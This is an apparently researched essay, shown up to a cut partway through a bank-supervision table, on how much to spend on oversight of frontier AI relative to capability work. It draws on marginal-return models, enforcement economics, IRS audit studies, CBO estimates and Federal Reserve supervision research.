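# How much to spend on oversight of frontier AI relative to its development

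## Oversight budgets, marginal returns and ratios

Oversight of frontier AI is the work of finding, preventing and correcting harm from the most capable AI systems. The companies that build these systems do some of it when they study how to make models safe, test them before release and monitor them in use. Governments do some of it through inspection, auditing and enforcement. This work uses money, skilled people and computer chips that could otherwise go into making AI more powerful, so companies and governments have to decide, openly or by default, how much to spend on it relative to development. Tax authorities, bank supervisors, factory inspectorates and pollution agencies have faced the same kind of decision for decades, and economists have measured what some of them achieved by spending more.

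*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The 6% applies only to research and development, so multiplying the two figures would not give Anthropic's safety spending. Whether 6% is too little depends on what the next dollar of safety work would achieve and what the same dollar would achieve elsewhere.

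### What counts as oversight

Oversight spending is money, staff or computing power (compute) used to find, prevent or correct harm from AI. Capability spending is money, staff or compute used to make AI systems more powerful. Compute is measured in hours of AI chip use or in dollars. Running finished models for customers, called external inference, belongs to neither category, although some of what customers type may later be used for training.

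A company's own researchers can examine everything and change a training run the same day, but the company has little financial reason to spend more on oversight once additional spending no longer protects its own interests, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. A public agency can take all of that harm into account, but it usually knows less about the systems. Its budget can also be a poor measure of its effect, because the company pays for the tests an inspector orders. A small regulator with strong powers may therefore lead companies to spend a good deal on oversight, while a larger one without those powers may lead to no such spending.

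Much research improves both safety and capabilities, so anyone comparing spending on the two has to decide how to count it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Similarly, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, regard the boundary as too fuzzy for perfect classification and would rather label some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as safety. This approach suits their purpose of slowing AI development by restricting compute, but it would undercount the safety work a company does.

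The choice of denominator matters about as much. Dean and Larsen give an invented breakdown of one company's compute: 64% on capabilities research, 4% on other research, 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse, 21% on serving customers (including 2% that feeds back into training) and 7% idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, then oversight, including the classifiers, takes 8% of the company's compute, or one chip-hour for every eight used for capabilities research. Safety research alone takes just under 6% of the compute used for research.

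The safety share also depends on whether it is measured in dollars, staff or compute. A company might have 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each and a research compute bill of $4 billion. If 200 of the researchers work on safety and use 6% of the compute, the safety share is 20% by staff, 6% by compute and 8.8% by dollars. If the compute bill then quadruples, which is roughly the yearly growth reported for Anthropic's compute spending (You), while staffing and safety's share of compute stay the same, the dollar share falls to 6.8%.

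Anthropic cautioned that safety's share of its compute does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. Headcount increasingly misses work too, since work done by AI agents appears in the compute bill and not on the payroll. According to the same article, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can seldom work out the dollar share. Epoch AI, a research group, put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but could not separate out staff costs. Compute leaves records, and Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the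 speed of AI development* (2026). That is a good reason to report compute, but it doesn't make compute the best measure of effort.

### Marginal and average return

The average return to oversight is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar, given what the agency or company already spends. Budget decisions depend on the marginal return, which can differ greatly from the average return.

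Suppose an inspectorate's first million dollars prevents $20 million of harm, its second prevents $6 million and its third prevents $1 million. At a budget of $3 million the average return is 9 to 1, but a fourth million would probably prevent less than $1 million of harm. Returns fall like this when inspectors use targeting, which means choosing whom to inspect by expected risk or expected benefit, because they visit the worst sites first. Returns can also rise with spending. A new agency may see no return on its first few million dollars, spent on a laboratory and training, and then a large return on the next million.

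A high marginal return is a reason to spend more. How much more depends on how fast the return falls as the budget grows, which can't be inferred from a single measurement at today's budget. Suppose the next dollar spent on oversight returns $5 at today's budget and 5/*x*^*e* dollars at *x* times today's budget. The exponent *e* is an elasticity, so when the budget rises by 1%, the marginal return falls by about *e* percent. Spending should increase until the next dollar returns only $1, which happens when 5/*x*^*e* = 1, or *x* = 5^(1/*e*).

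| *e* | Best budget, as a multiple of today's | Marginal return after doubling the budget | Net gain from a fivefold budget, in multiples of today's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 0 |

The same 5-to-1 return is therefore consistent with budgets from a little over twice to twenty-five times the present one. Larger returns widen the range. A return of 12 to 1, which economists have estimated for US tax audits of high earners, would justify 3.5 times today's budget at *e* = 2 and 144 times at *e* = 0.5, if this curve held that far out, which is hard to believe.

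The last column of the table shows the total return on the additional dollars minus their cost. An agency that guesses *e* = 1 and multiplies its budget by five does well if returns fall slowly, though it gets only about half of the possible gain. If *e* is 2, losses on the later dollars cancel the gains on the earlier ones. The agency can avoid this mistake by doubling its budget and measuring again. After a doubling, the marginal return would be 3.5, 2.5 or 1.25 in the three cases, and an agency with decent data could tell these apart. A study of enforcement at two or more levels of spending is therefore much more useful to a budget-setter than a precise estimate at one level.

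### When a fixed ratio is right

Many proposals for AI oversight take the form of a fixed share, such as a set percentage of research spending for safety. A simple model shows when that is the right form for a rule. Let *C* be capability spending and *S* oversight spending, and suppose the value of the result is *C*^*a* × *S*^*b*. The exponents are again elasticities: 1% more oversight raises value by about *b* percent. The total budget *B* = *C* + *S* does not change. At the best split, moving a dollar from one side to the other makes no difference to value, which requires *a*/*C* = *b*/*S*. Substituting *C* = *B* − *S* and rearranging gives

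*S*/*B* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the best safety share is 25%, or one dollar of oversight for every three of capability. This share doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a company that grows tenfold should keep it the same. That makes a fixed ratio attractive to anyone writing a rule for an industry whose budgets multiply every year.

Economists often use this form, which they call Cobb-Douglas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company buys both from one budget, the formula above puts 45% of the money into compute. The form is plausible there because both inputs contribute to the same product, and researchers need chips to test their ideas just as chips need researchers to give them something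 worth running.

Safety and capability fit this model less well. In the model, the exponents stay the same at every scale. But if testing an AI system costs much the same however large the system is, the right share for safety falls as budgets grow. If more capable systems are disproportionately harder to control, the right share rises, and a ratio that was right one year is too low the next. The model also has no catastrophes, and more capability is always good in itself, whatever the state of safety. With the exponents above, a company that spent 10% on safety when it should have spent 25% would lose only about 4% of the value, and one that spent 50% would lose about 5%. These losses are small only because the curve is smooth. If disaster became likely below some level of oversight, spending too little would do far more harm than spending too much.

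Someone also has to choose *b* in the formula, and the choice depends on whose losses count. A company for which safety work is worth half as much as it is to society would use *b* = 0.05 and settle on 14%, compared with 25% for society. The company's calculation would be correct for its own losses, so this gap is the argument for involving the state.

### Penalties and inspection

One way for the state to close that gap is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. The modern economics of enforcement starts from the observation that heavy penalties look cheaper than inspectors. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) has the state choose how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the probability of catching an offender, and separately choose the size of the punishment. An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the product of the two. A 10% chance of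 a $1 million fine and a 1% chance of a $10 million fine both cost the offender $100,000 on average, but the second takes far fewer inspectors. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, the state should push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment to match.

Becker did not think this described actual criminals. Studies of American felonies usually found that the probability of conviction had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. In Becker's framework, this means that offenders like risk, and a policy of rare, enormous penalties no longer works best. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, raises a different objection for people who dislike risk. Ruinous fines on an unlucky few are then a real cost to society, so smaller fines and more frequent detection can be better even though detection costs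 more.

Polinsky and Shavell also derive the rule for when to stop spending on enforcement. If one more dollar persuades a few more people to comply, society avoids the harm they would have done, and they give up whatever they would have gained. The agency should keep spending until the harm avoided minus the gains forgone, summed over everyone the last dollar deters, equals one dollar. Beyond that point it should tolerate some violations, because catching them costs more than it is worth. Fines do not count as a benefit because they only transfer money, so the amount collected does not measure the return in harm avoided.

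For AI, the penalty-only approach is weak because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. Polinsky and Shavell show that the right fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, and that deterrence falls short when the violator owns less than this. Suppose that skipping a safeguard raises the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, and that the company could pay $20 billion before it went bankrupt. Skipping the safeguard does $1 billion of expected harm. If the company is fined only after an accident, its expected fine is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, even if investigators are certain to trace the accident to its cause. If the safeguard costs $500 million, it is well worth having for society, but the company saves money by skipping it. Doubling the statutory fine would not change this, because the company already cannot pay the present one.

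Inspection before an accident avoids this problem because the state can fine the company for skipping a safeguard rather than for the disaster. The company can pay for the $1 billion of expected harm that skipping the safeguard causes. If inspectors catch one skipped safeguard in ten, the right fine is $10 billion. If they catch one in twenty, it is $20 billion, which is all the company has. One in twenty is therefore the lowest detection rate at which fines can work, and this minimum rises with the danger. If skipping a safeguard adds ten percentage points to the chance of the same accident, inspectors must catch half of all cases. Above twenty points, fines fail even if inspectors catch every case, and the state has to rely on prison for the people responsible or on officials with the power to stop the work.

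## Tax audits at the US Internal Revenue Service

Tax auditing is one of the few kinds of inspection whose costs and results are both in dollars, so economists can measure its return more directly than that of a factory visit or a bank examination. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits some people at random, which lets researchers study how an audit changes what people pay later. The IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for the 2022 tax year, $539 billion of it because they reported less than they owed, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

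*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) provides the main estimates of how the return on audits varies with income. It estimates that another dollar spent auditing taxpayers above the 90th percentile of income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those below the median. These totals are built up in three steps, each adding uncertainty: calculating what past audits cost and collected, estimating what additional audits would cost and collect, and adding the tax that people pay in later years because of an audit.

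### What an audit costs and collects

Boning and colleagues study in-person audits of individuals, leaving out companies and most of the cheaper audits the IRS conducts by post. IRS logs record how long each employee spent on each case and how much money each stage produced, from the first examination to collection. The agency's internal accounts add the cost of managers, buildings, computers and the hours auditors spend on other things. Wages for the hours spent on audits make up only 20% of the full cost, so counting only those wages would overstate the return fivefold.

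Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) give typical figures in a working version of the study. An audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution takes 28 hours, costs $5,218 in total and brings in about $5,000. An audit of someone in the top 0.1% takes 65 hours, uses better-paid staff, costs $15,170 and brings in about $95,000. The initial return per dollar of cost is $0.96 for the bottom half, $3.2 for the 99th to 99.9th percentile and $6.3 for the top 0.1%. For all in-person audits together, it is $2.17.

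This estimate is the most precise part of the study because it is based on the agency's own records of its audits. The main judgement is how to divide overheads among cases. But $2.17 is the average return, and a budget decision should be based on the marginal return, which is the return on an additional dollar of spending.

### What the next audit would collect

The audit rate fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014, and Boning and colleagues use this fall to estimate the value of the lost audits. Revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same, both overall and within income groups. It would have risen if the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first, so the audits it gave up had been about as productive as those it kept.

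That is surprising for an agency whose purpose is to collect money. Boning and colleagues point to IRS guidelines for auditors to keep a balanced mix of cases, chosen on several criteria besides revenue. Since the IRS had not been ranking its audits by expected revenue, restoring the lost audits should bring in roughly the average amount per audit.

Additional audits also cost less than average ones, because some overheads do not grow with the number of cases. Boning and colleagues estimate from the accounts and past IRS budget requests that about 27% of total costs would stay fixed in a major expansion. Dividing the average return of $2.17 by 0.73 gives a marginal return of about $3. The marginal return would usually be lower than the average, but here the fixed costs make it higher.

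The study has good evidence on revenue for the range of audit rates that the IRS actually used. Returning from the 2014 rate to the 2010 rate would raise it by two-thirds, and the study has no comparable evidence for much larger increases. The estimate that 27% of costs are fixed is less certain, because it comes from classifying costs rather than observing how they changed. If no costs were fixed, every marginal return in the study would be 27% lower.

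### What people pay after an audit

Most of the estimated return comes in later years, because people who have been audited report more tax afterwards, an effect economists call specific deterrence. Boning and colleagues leave out the separate deterrent effect on people who only hear about audits. To measure specific deterrence, they use the National Research Program, under which the IRS selects returns for audit at random, and match the people audited with similar people who were not. Comparing people who had ordinary audits with everyone else would not measure the effect, because the IRS chooses people for those audits whose returns look suspicious.

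The audited group paid more tax throughout the 14 years of available data. Discounted to the year of the audit, the additional payments came to 3.2 times what the audit itself collected. Each dollar collected in an audit therefore corresponds to $4.20 in total revenue.

| Taxpayers | Average initial return | Marginal initial return | Marginal return with later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.96 | 1.31 | just over 5 |
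| 90th to 99th percentile | about 2.2 | about 3.1 | nearly 13 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 3.2 | about 4.3 | 18.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 6.3 | 8.6 | 36.0 |
| All in-person audits | 2.17 | about 3.0 | about 12.5 |

Boning and colleagues report most of these returns, in dollars per dollar of cost. The ones marked "about" come from applying the same arithmetic to their figures.

Later payments make up about three-quarters of every total in the last column, so the result depends heavily on the 3.2 figure. Studies in Denmark, Britain and other countries give that figure some support. They found that audited taxpayers paid an additional 20% to 35% of the initial audit revenue each year. Over 14 years, that would add up to 2.8 to 4.9 times the initial revenue, before discounting.

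The estimate for high earners is more disputed. In an earlier American study, DeBacker and co-authors used the same random audits and found no positive effect in the top fifth of incomes. Boning and colleagues attribute that result to a failure to adjust for the fact that people who have an unusually good year tend to earn less afterwards, and so pay less tax whether or not they are audited. With this adjustment, they find that audits have a similar effect across income groups. They have too few cases to measure the effect precisely in the top 1%, so the returns of 18.2 and 36.0 depend on the assumption that the richest taxpayers react like everyone else.

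All the totals also extrapolate from random audits to audits the IRS selects. Selected audits usually find more unpaid tax, but later payments may not rise proportionally. For example, the unpaid tax may be on a one-off windfall, leaving nothing to correct in later years.

### Why a dollar of revenue is worth less than a dollar

The $12 that an audit brings in is a transfer, like the fines in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, and collecting it takes up the auditor's time and the taxpayer's. Society gains only if the government uses the money better than the taxpayer would have, or uses it to cut another tax that discourages people from working or investing.

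Slemrod and Yitzhaki argued in *The Optimal Size of a Tax Collection Agency* (1987) that a tax agency is too large if its last auditor brings in only enough revenue to cover their own cost. In Keen and Slemrod's (2017) general model of tax administration, the best policy balances the marginal costs and benefits of enforcement against each other and against those of changing tax rates. Additional audits are therefore worthwhile only if they raise money more cheaply than higher tax rates would.

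Boning and colleagues test this with the marginal value of public funds. For an audit, this is the amount that taxpayers would pay to avoid the audit, divided by the revenue left after the IRS has covered its costs. A lower figure means that the government raises money at less cost to the public. In the 2023 version, the figure was $1.13 for audits in the 90th to 99th percentiles and $1.40 for the bottom half, though they later revised both numbers. If an audit costs the IRS $1 and collects $13, taxpayers lose $13 and the Treasury gains $12, and 13/12 is about $1.08. The rest of each figure is the taxpayer's time and trouble, which Boning and colleagues take from an IRS survey.

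Researchers have concluded that audits raise revenue at a lower welfare cost than other policies do. The advantage is clearest for high-income taxpayers, because the welfare cost per dollar raised falls with income for audits but typically rises with income for tax rate increases.

The same measure shows roughly where the audit budget should stop. Suppose that raising a dollar through ordinary taxes costs the public $1.30, counting the work and investment that the tax discourages. Suppose also that an audit causes 50 cents' worth of trouble for each dollar the IRS spends, which is about what the 2023 figures imply for high earners. If the return is *R*, the audit beats ordinary taxation when

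(*R* + 0.5)/(*R* − 1) < 1.3,

which means when *R* is above 6. The IRS should then stop expanding when the next dollar raises $6, well before it raises only $1. If the return starts at 12 and falls in proportion as the budget grows (an elasticity of 1), stopping at $1 would mean a budget twelve times as large. Stopping at $6 would mean doubling it.

The $6 threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to $4 if ordinary taxes cost the public $1.50 per dollar raised, and rises to $8.50 if they cost $1.20. The calculation also assumes that a dollar a tax evader illegally keeps is worth as much as anyone else's, which many people would reject. Someone who gave the evader's loss no weight, but still counted the trouble of the audit, would expand audits until the next dollar spent on them raised about $1.40.

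Inspections that prevent accidents do not need this correction, because a prevented accident is a real gain. Under the assumptions above, a return of 12 to 1 in tax revenue justifies only a doubling of the budget, and a return of 2 to 1 in harm avoided would justify the same increase if returns fell at the same rate. Applying the IRS figure directly to AI oversight would be a mistake for this reason alone.

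### Why the Congressional Budget Office expects less

In 2022 Congress voted to give the IRS $79.6 billion, available until 2031, on top of a regular budget of about $12 billion a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?* (2023) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, expected the money to bring in an additional $180 billion within the ten-year budget period. That is about $2.30 for each dollar of funding. For an earlier proposal of about the same size, CBO had expected $200 billion and the White House budget office $320 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates $120 Billion from IRS Funding Boost*.

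The $2.30 and $12 figures differ partly because they cover different things. Only $45.6 billion of the new money was for enforcement, and much of the rest went to computers and other support. CBO also has to predict the return on corporate audits, and it leaves out revenue that arrives after ten years. The rest of the difference comes from what CBO expects to happen when an agency grows quickly, as calculated in CBO (2024).

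The analysis starts from a benchmark return of 6.4, based on the IRS's own projections for new enforcement work. New staff bring in about 25% of this return in their first year, 75% in the second and all of it from the third. Experienced auditors have to take time away from auditing to train them. By the end of 2023, the IRS had hired fewer specialists for complex audits than it had planned.

CBO then assumes that the IRS will pursue its best cases first and find it harder to recruit good staff as it grows. The return therefore falls by 10% for every 10% increase in enforcement and related spending above a base of about $10 billion a year. CBO also assumes that taxpayers learn to get around new enforcement methods faster than the IRS can change them, which lowers the return by another 3% a year after 2026. By 2031, when CBO projected that enforcement and support spending would reach about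 $25 billion, these two adjustments alone would reduce the return on an additional dollar from $6.40 to about $2.

One adjustment instead raises the return, by 5% for every 8% increase in spending on taxpayer services and modern computer systems above a base of about $3 billion, because auditors with digital records get more done. An inspectorate that puts all its new money into inspectors may therefore get less from them than one that also pays for their tools.

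CBO's estimates of the effects of rescinding IRS funding show how steeply it expects the returns on that spending to fall. It assumes that the IRS would first cut spending planned for the final years, starting with the least productive work in those years.

| Funding withdrawn | Revenue lost by 2034 per dollar withdrawn |
|---|---|
| First $5 billion | $1.04 |
| Next $15 billion | $2.56 |
| Next $15 billion | $3.04 |

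Timing explains some of the difference between the rows, since more of the revenue from the first $5 billion would have arrived after 2034. Spreading that cut evenly over the years, instead of leaving it to the end, would roughly double the loss. Even so, with a stopping point of $6, the planned expansion would have been larger than was best for society, although nearly all of it would have reduced the deficit. With a stopping point of $1.40, most of the expansion would have been worthwhile.

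CBO expects the IRS to drop its weakest work first when money is short, but Boning and colleagues found that the agency cut good and bad audits alike from 2010 to 2014. If the IRS still chooses cases that way, returns on additional spending should fall more slowly than CBO assumes, though from a lower starting point than a more selective agency would have. The study provides little evidence about the training delays or the adaptation by taxpayers, because it covers a period when the agency was shrinking.

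The two sets of estimates are also not fully independent, because CBO raised its revenue projections in 2024 in response to the 2023 version of the audit study. CBO now assumes that after a field audit, individuals increase their voluntary payments by about 20% of what the audit collected, and that the effect lasts about ten years. If the 20% applies to each year, later payments total about twice the initial revenue, compared with 3.2 times in the study. CBO assumes no such effect for companies and cites research in which corporations reported less tax relative to income immediately after an audit, so the 12-to-1 return may not apply to inspections of companies.

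CBO's estimates have changed considerably with new evidence and methods. Its estimate of the revenue lost from a $20 billion cut to IRS funding rose from $38 billion to $66 billion within a year, according to CRFB's *IRS Cuts Would Cause $66 Billion of Revenue Loss*.

Official accounts also show no return on additional enforcement money. A budget rule known as Guideline 14 bars Congress from counting the revenue that such money is expected to bring in, so the 2022 funding appeared only as a cost of $79.6 billion. The rule protects the budget from optimistic promises, but it also makes a new enforcement programme look worse on paper than almost anyone believes it is. When Congress withdraws enforcement money, the lost revenue does count. CBO (2023) estimated, for example, that taking back $25.0 billion would reduce revenue by $48.8 billion.

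### A larger expansion in Indonesia

Evidence from a large, lasting increase in enforcement capacity is rare. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) studied one in Indonesia, where the tax authority moved the largest firms in each region from ordinary tax offices to special offices for medium-sized taxpayers, which had far more staff per firm. The paper compared the firms that moved with similar firms that stayed behind, and found that the move more than doubled tax revenue from the affected firms over six years. The government would have had to raise the corporate tax rate by about 8 percentage points to collect as much from those firms.

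The effect grew over the six years, whereas CBO expects the return on new enforcement to shrink as taxpayers adapt. Basri and colleagues suggest that the effect grew because officials in the new offices watched large and small firms more evenly, so a firm had less to gain from staying or looking small. In an ordinary office, a firm that grew attracted more attention from the tax authority, which acted like an extra tax on growth.

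The reform changed how the offices worked as well as how many people they employed, so its results can't be attributed to added inspectors alone. Indonesia also started from a much lower level of tax collection than the United States, with more easy gains available. The reform does show that a large increase in capacity can pay off for years when the agency starts out thinly staffed and concentrates on the firms with the most tax at stake.

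### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The IRS hired quickly with its new money, then lost staff even faster. More than 25,000 employees left through layoffs and early retirement in 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published figures on the results in August 2026.

| Fiscal year | Audit and collection staff at year-end | Revenue from audits | All enforcement revenue | Audits started, income over $400,000 | Audits started, partnerships |
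|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,098 | $7.1 billion | $86.1 billion | 35,000 | 6,709 |
| 2024 | 27,217 | $10.0 billion | $98.7 billion | 58,000 | 2,285 |
| 2025 | 19,612 | $6.5 billion | $93.8 billion | 43,000 | 1,589 |

Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that only 17,517 of these staff remained by January 10, 2026. The supplementary enforcement money had run out ten days earlier. Taxgirl reports estimated enforcement spending of $5.1 billion for fiscal 2026, down from $7.2 billion the year before.

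Staff grew by 35% in 2024 and audit revenue by 41%. In 2025 staff fell by 27% and audit revenue by 35%. Revenue moved slightly more than in proportion to staff in both years, but these changes do not show how staffing affects revenue, because the effects are delayed. Audits can take years to close, and CBO estimates that a new auditor is only a quarter as productive as an experienced one in the first year. Much of the revenue in both years must have come from cases that the IRS opened earlier. Officials in the division for small businesses and the self-employed also stopped opening audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year, because they did not know what resources they would have. Some of the fall in revenue in 2025 may therefore have come from uncertainty and disruption, as well as from the smaller workforce.

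Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, because 87% of it came from collecting debts that the IRS already knew about. Automatic payment notices, which the IRS had suspended during and after the pandemic and restarted in February 2024, boosted those collections. Treasury officials later reported a 12% rise in enforcement revenue for the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Total revenue can rise while auditing declines, so it is a poor measure of how much unreported tax the agency is still finding. Revenue per employee in the automated collection system rose by 88% in 2025, but the inspector general warned that the restarted notices and the use of year-end staff numbers probably account for much of this.

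The partnership figures suggest that growth can disrupt an agency too. The IRS started two-thirds fewer partnership audits in 2024 than in 2023, although its workforce was growing and large partnerships were one of its priorities. The inspector general attributed the two-year decline to a reorganisation, staff moves and delays in training, followed by the job cuts. Judging the expansion by that number after one year would have suggested that more money produced fewer audits.

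The cuts should eventually let economists measure audit returns at a second, much lower level of spending. So far they look more like the broad reductions of 2010 to 2014 than the selective ones that CBO expects. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025, and 27% fewer of those with incomes above $400,000, where the returns are highest. The additional tax that auditors proposed after field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. The additional tax proposed after audits by post, which are cheaper, rose in 2025 from $6.0 billion to $7.7 billion.

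## Bank supervision and securities enforcement

The benefits of bank examinations are harder to measure than the revenue from tax audits, because they are losses and failures that never happen. Economists have to estimate how a bank would have fared with less attention from its supervisors. They can try this in the United States because staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, record how many hours they spend on individual banks.

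Supervision is the continuing examination of a firm by officials who can demand changes. Writing the rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, is a separate job. Supervisors meet a bank's managers, read its internal reports and rate it from 1 (least concern) to 5. When they find a weakness, they usually send the bank a confidential instruction to fix it by a deadline. If the bank does too little, they can issue public orders, impose fines, and limit its growth, dividends and mergers.

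Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks that receive more hours of supervision have more bad loans, more volatile earnings and lower profits. Supervisors spend their time on banks in trouble, so simply comparing banks by hours doesn't show what supervision achieves.

### Similar banks in different districts

Hirtle and colleagues get around the problem by using the boundaries of the Fed's twelve districts, which were drawn under a 1913 law. A regional Reserve Bank in each district supervises the banking groups headquartered there and pays special attention to the largest, however small they are by national standards. In 2014 the largest group in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the fifth largest in the New York district had $516 billion. A bank with $20 billion in assets can therefore get more attention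 in one district than it would in another.

The study counts a bank as "top" if it is among the five largest in its district or within 25% of the size of the fifth-largest. From 2006 to 2014, top banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity, performance and rating would predict.

Hirtle and colleagues used propensity score matching to compare outcomes. For each quarter from 1991 to 2014, they estimated how likely a bank was to be top in its district, given its size, number of legal entities, mix of business, type of charter, stock market listing and share of local deposits. They then paired each top bank with the two lower-ranked banks in other districts whose estimated likelihood was closest to its own. This produced 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks with matches. In the years with data on supervisory hours, the top banks received about twice as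 many as their matches.

The top banks had nonperforming loan ratios (the share of loans on which borrowers have fallen well behind) 15 to 25% lower, and their return on assets varied about 40% less. They were no less profitable, and any difference in growth was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gap in bad loans arose during downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

The evidence on bad loans is weaker than that range suggests. The 25% figure comes from the simple matched comparison and is significant only at the 10% level. When Hirtle and colleagues also controlled for conditions in each district in each quarter, a difference this large would have arisen by chance about 16% of the time. The evidence on earnings volatility is stronger. They estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduces it by 9 to 10%, and that a bank without those hours would need additional capital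 equal to 1.5 to 2% of its assets to be equally far from default.

A 15 to 25% reduction in bad loans from doubling supervisory hours works out to a reduction of 0.2 to 0.4% for each 1% increase in hours. A separate estimate in the study, that 20% more hours lowers the bad-loan ratio by 5%, implies about 0.3%. Nobody has measured the effect at a third level of staffing, but assuming a constant elasticity of 0.3, the marginal return would fall by about 1.3% for each 1% increase in hours, and doubling the staff would cut it by about 60%.

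Size rank is also not random. Top banks may have better managers or more loyal customers, though the results were similar when Hirtle and colleagues also matched on recent profits, growth and market value. The study excludes the largest banks because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere resembles them. The largest top bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. The findings therefore don't cover the few giants whose failure would be worst, and any such study of the leading AI companies would have the same gap.

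### How supervisors divide their hours

If a Reserve Bank has a fixed number of staff, more attention to one bank means less for its neighbours. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, built a model of this choice and fitted it to the hours that Fed staff recorded from 1998 to 2014 on about 770 banking groups with at least $1 billion in assets. In the model, the probability that a bank is in distress next year is

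*P* = Φ(*r* − *γ* log(*H*/*A*^*α*)).

Here *r* is the bank's own riskiness, *H* the hours of supervision and *A* the bank's assets. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the score in brackets into a probability. A high *γ* means supervision is effective, and *α* measures how quickly the hours needed grow with the bank's size.

Supervisors in each district give every bank a weight *W*, which reflects how much its distress would matter to them. They then divide their hours to make the sum of *W* × *P* as small as possible. At the best division, moving an hour from one bank to another brings no gain, so

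*W* × (fall in *P* from one more hour) = *Λ*

at every bank in the district. *Λ* is the shadow cost of supervisors' time, which is what one more hour would be worth to the district. It is a marginal return, expressed in distress avoided and not in dollars.

To estimate *γ*, Eisenbach and colleagues used three sources of variation in supervisory hours that were unrelated to a bank's own health. A bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more. It gets more hours when it ranks among the largest in the district, as in the matching study. Small, simple, healthy banks need an examination only every second year, so their hours rise in examination years and fall in the years between.

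With all three sources of variation combined, doubling a bank's supervisory hours had an estimated effect of reducing the probability of severe stress, meaning failure or a rating of 4 or 5 within the next year, by 2.3 percentage points. The average probability was 5.3%. For banks already rated 3 or worse, the reduction was about 8 points. The 2.3-point figure counts a doubling as one full unit of log *H*, but a doubling is only 0.69 of a unit, so the reduction is probably nearer 1.6 points, which is still large. Without the three sources of variation, the estimated effect was zero.

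#### Economies of scale

The estimates of *α* are 0.52 for severe stress, 0.60 for failure and 0.76 for low profits, though the last is not reliably below 1. If *α* is 0.6, a bank twice as large needs about 50% more hours to reach the same level of safety, and splitting a bank in half would raise the total hours needed by about a third.

In practice, supervisory hours rise almost in proportion to assets. Eisenbach and colleagues infer that supervisors put more weight on large banks, whose distress can spread to others. Large banks need fewer hours per dollar of assets for the same level of scrutiny, but their failure may do disproportionate harm, so a fixed ratio of supervisors to assets is right only if the two effects cancel out.

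Judging by the inferred weights, supervisors also respond too little to bank ratings. A bank rated 3 gets nearly four times the hours of an equally large bank rated 1, but the gap should be wider given how much more good an hour does at a weak bank. The actual allocation is about 70% of the way from ignoring ratings to responding to them fully. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overweight the very small chance that a sound bank fails, or underestimate the danger at weak ones.

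#### Scarce staff and the financial crisis

The shadow cost of supervisory hours rose by more than 50% between 2006 and 2009 and stayed high through 2011. New firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had come under the Fed's supervision, and by 2010 almost a third of banks had a rating of 3 or worse. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by about half, but so gradually that the shadow cost did not return to its 2006 level until 2014.

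Meanwhile, supervisory staff shifted towards the largest firms. After 2008, hours at banks with $10 billion or more in assets rose by about 90%, adjusting for size and rating, while hours at smaller banks fell by more than 20%. Eisenbach and colleagues used the model to simulate other arrangements. The table shows the resulting change in the probability of severe stress, in percentage points.

| | Banks under $10 billion | Banks of $10 billion or more | All banks, counted equally | All banks, weighted by assets |
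|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability, 1998–2014 (%) | 5.88 | 3.03 | 5.34 | 3.38 |
| Staffing at 2014 levels from 2007 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.49 |
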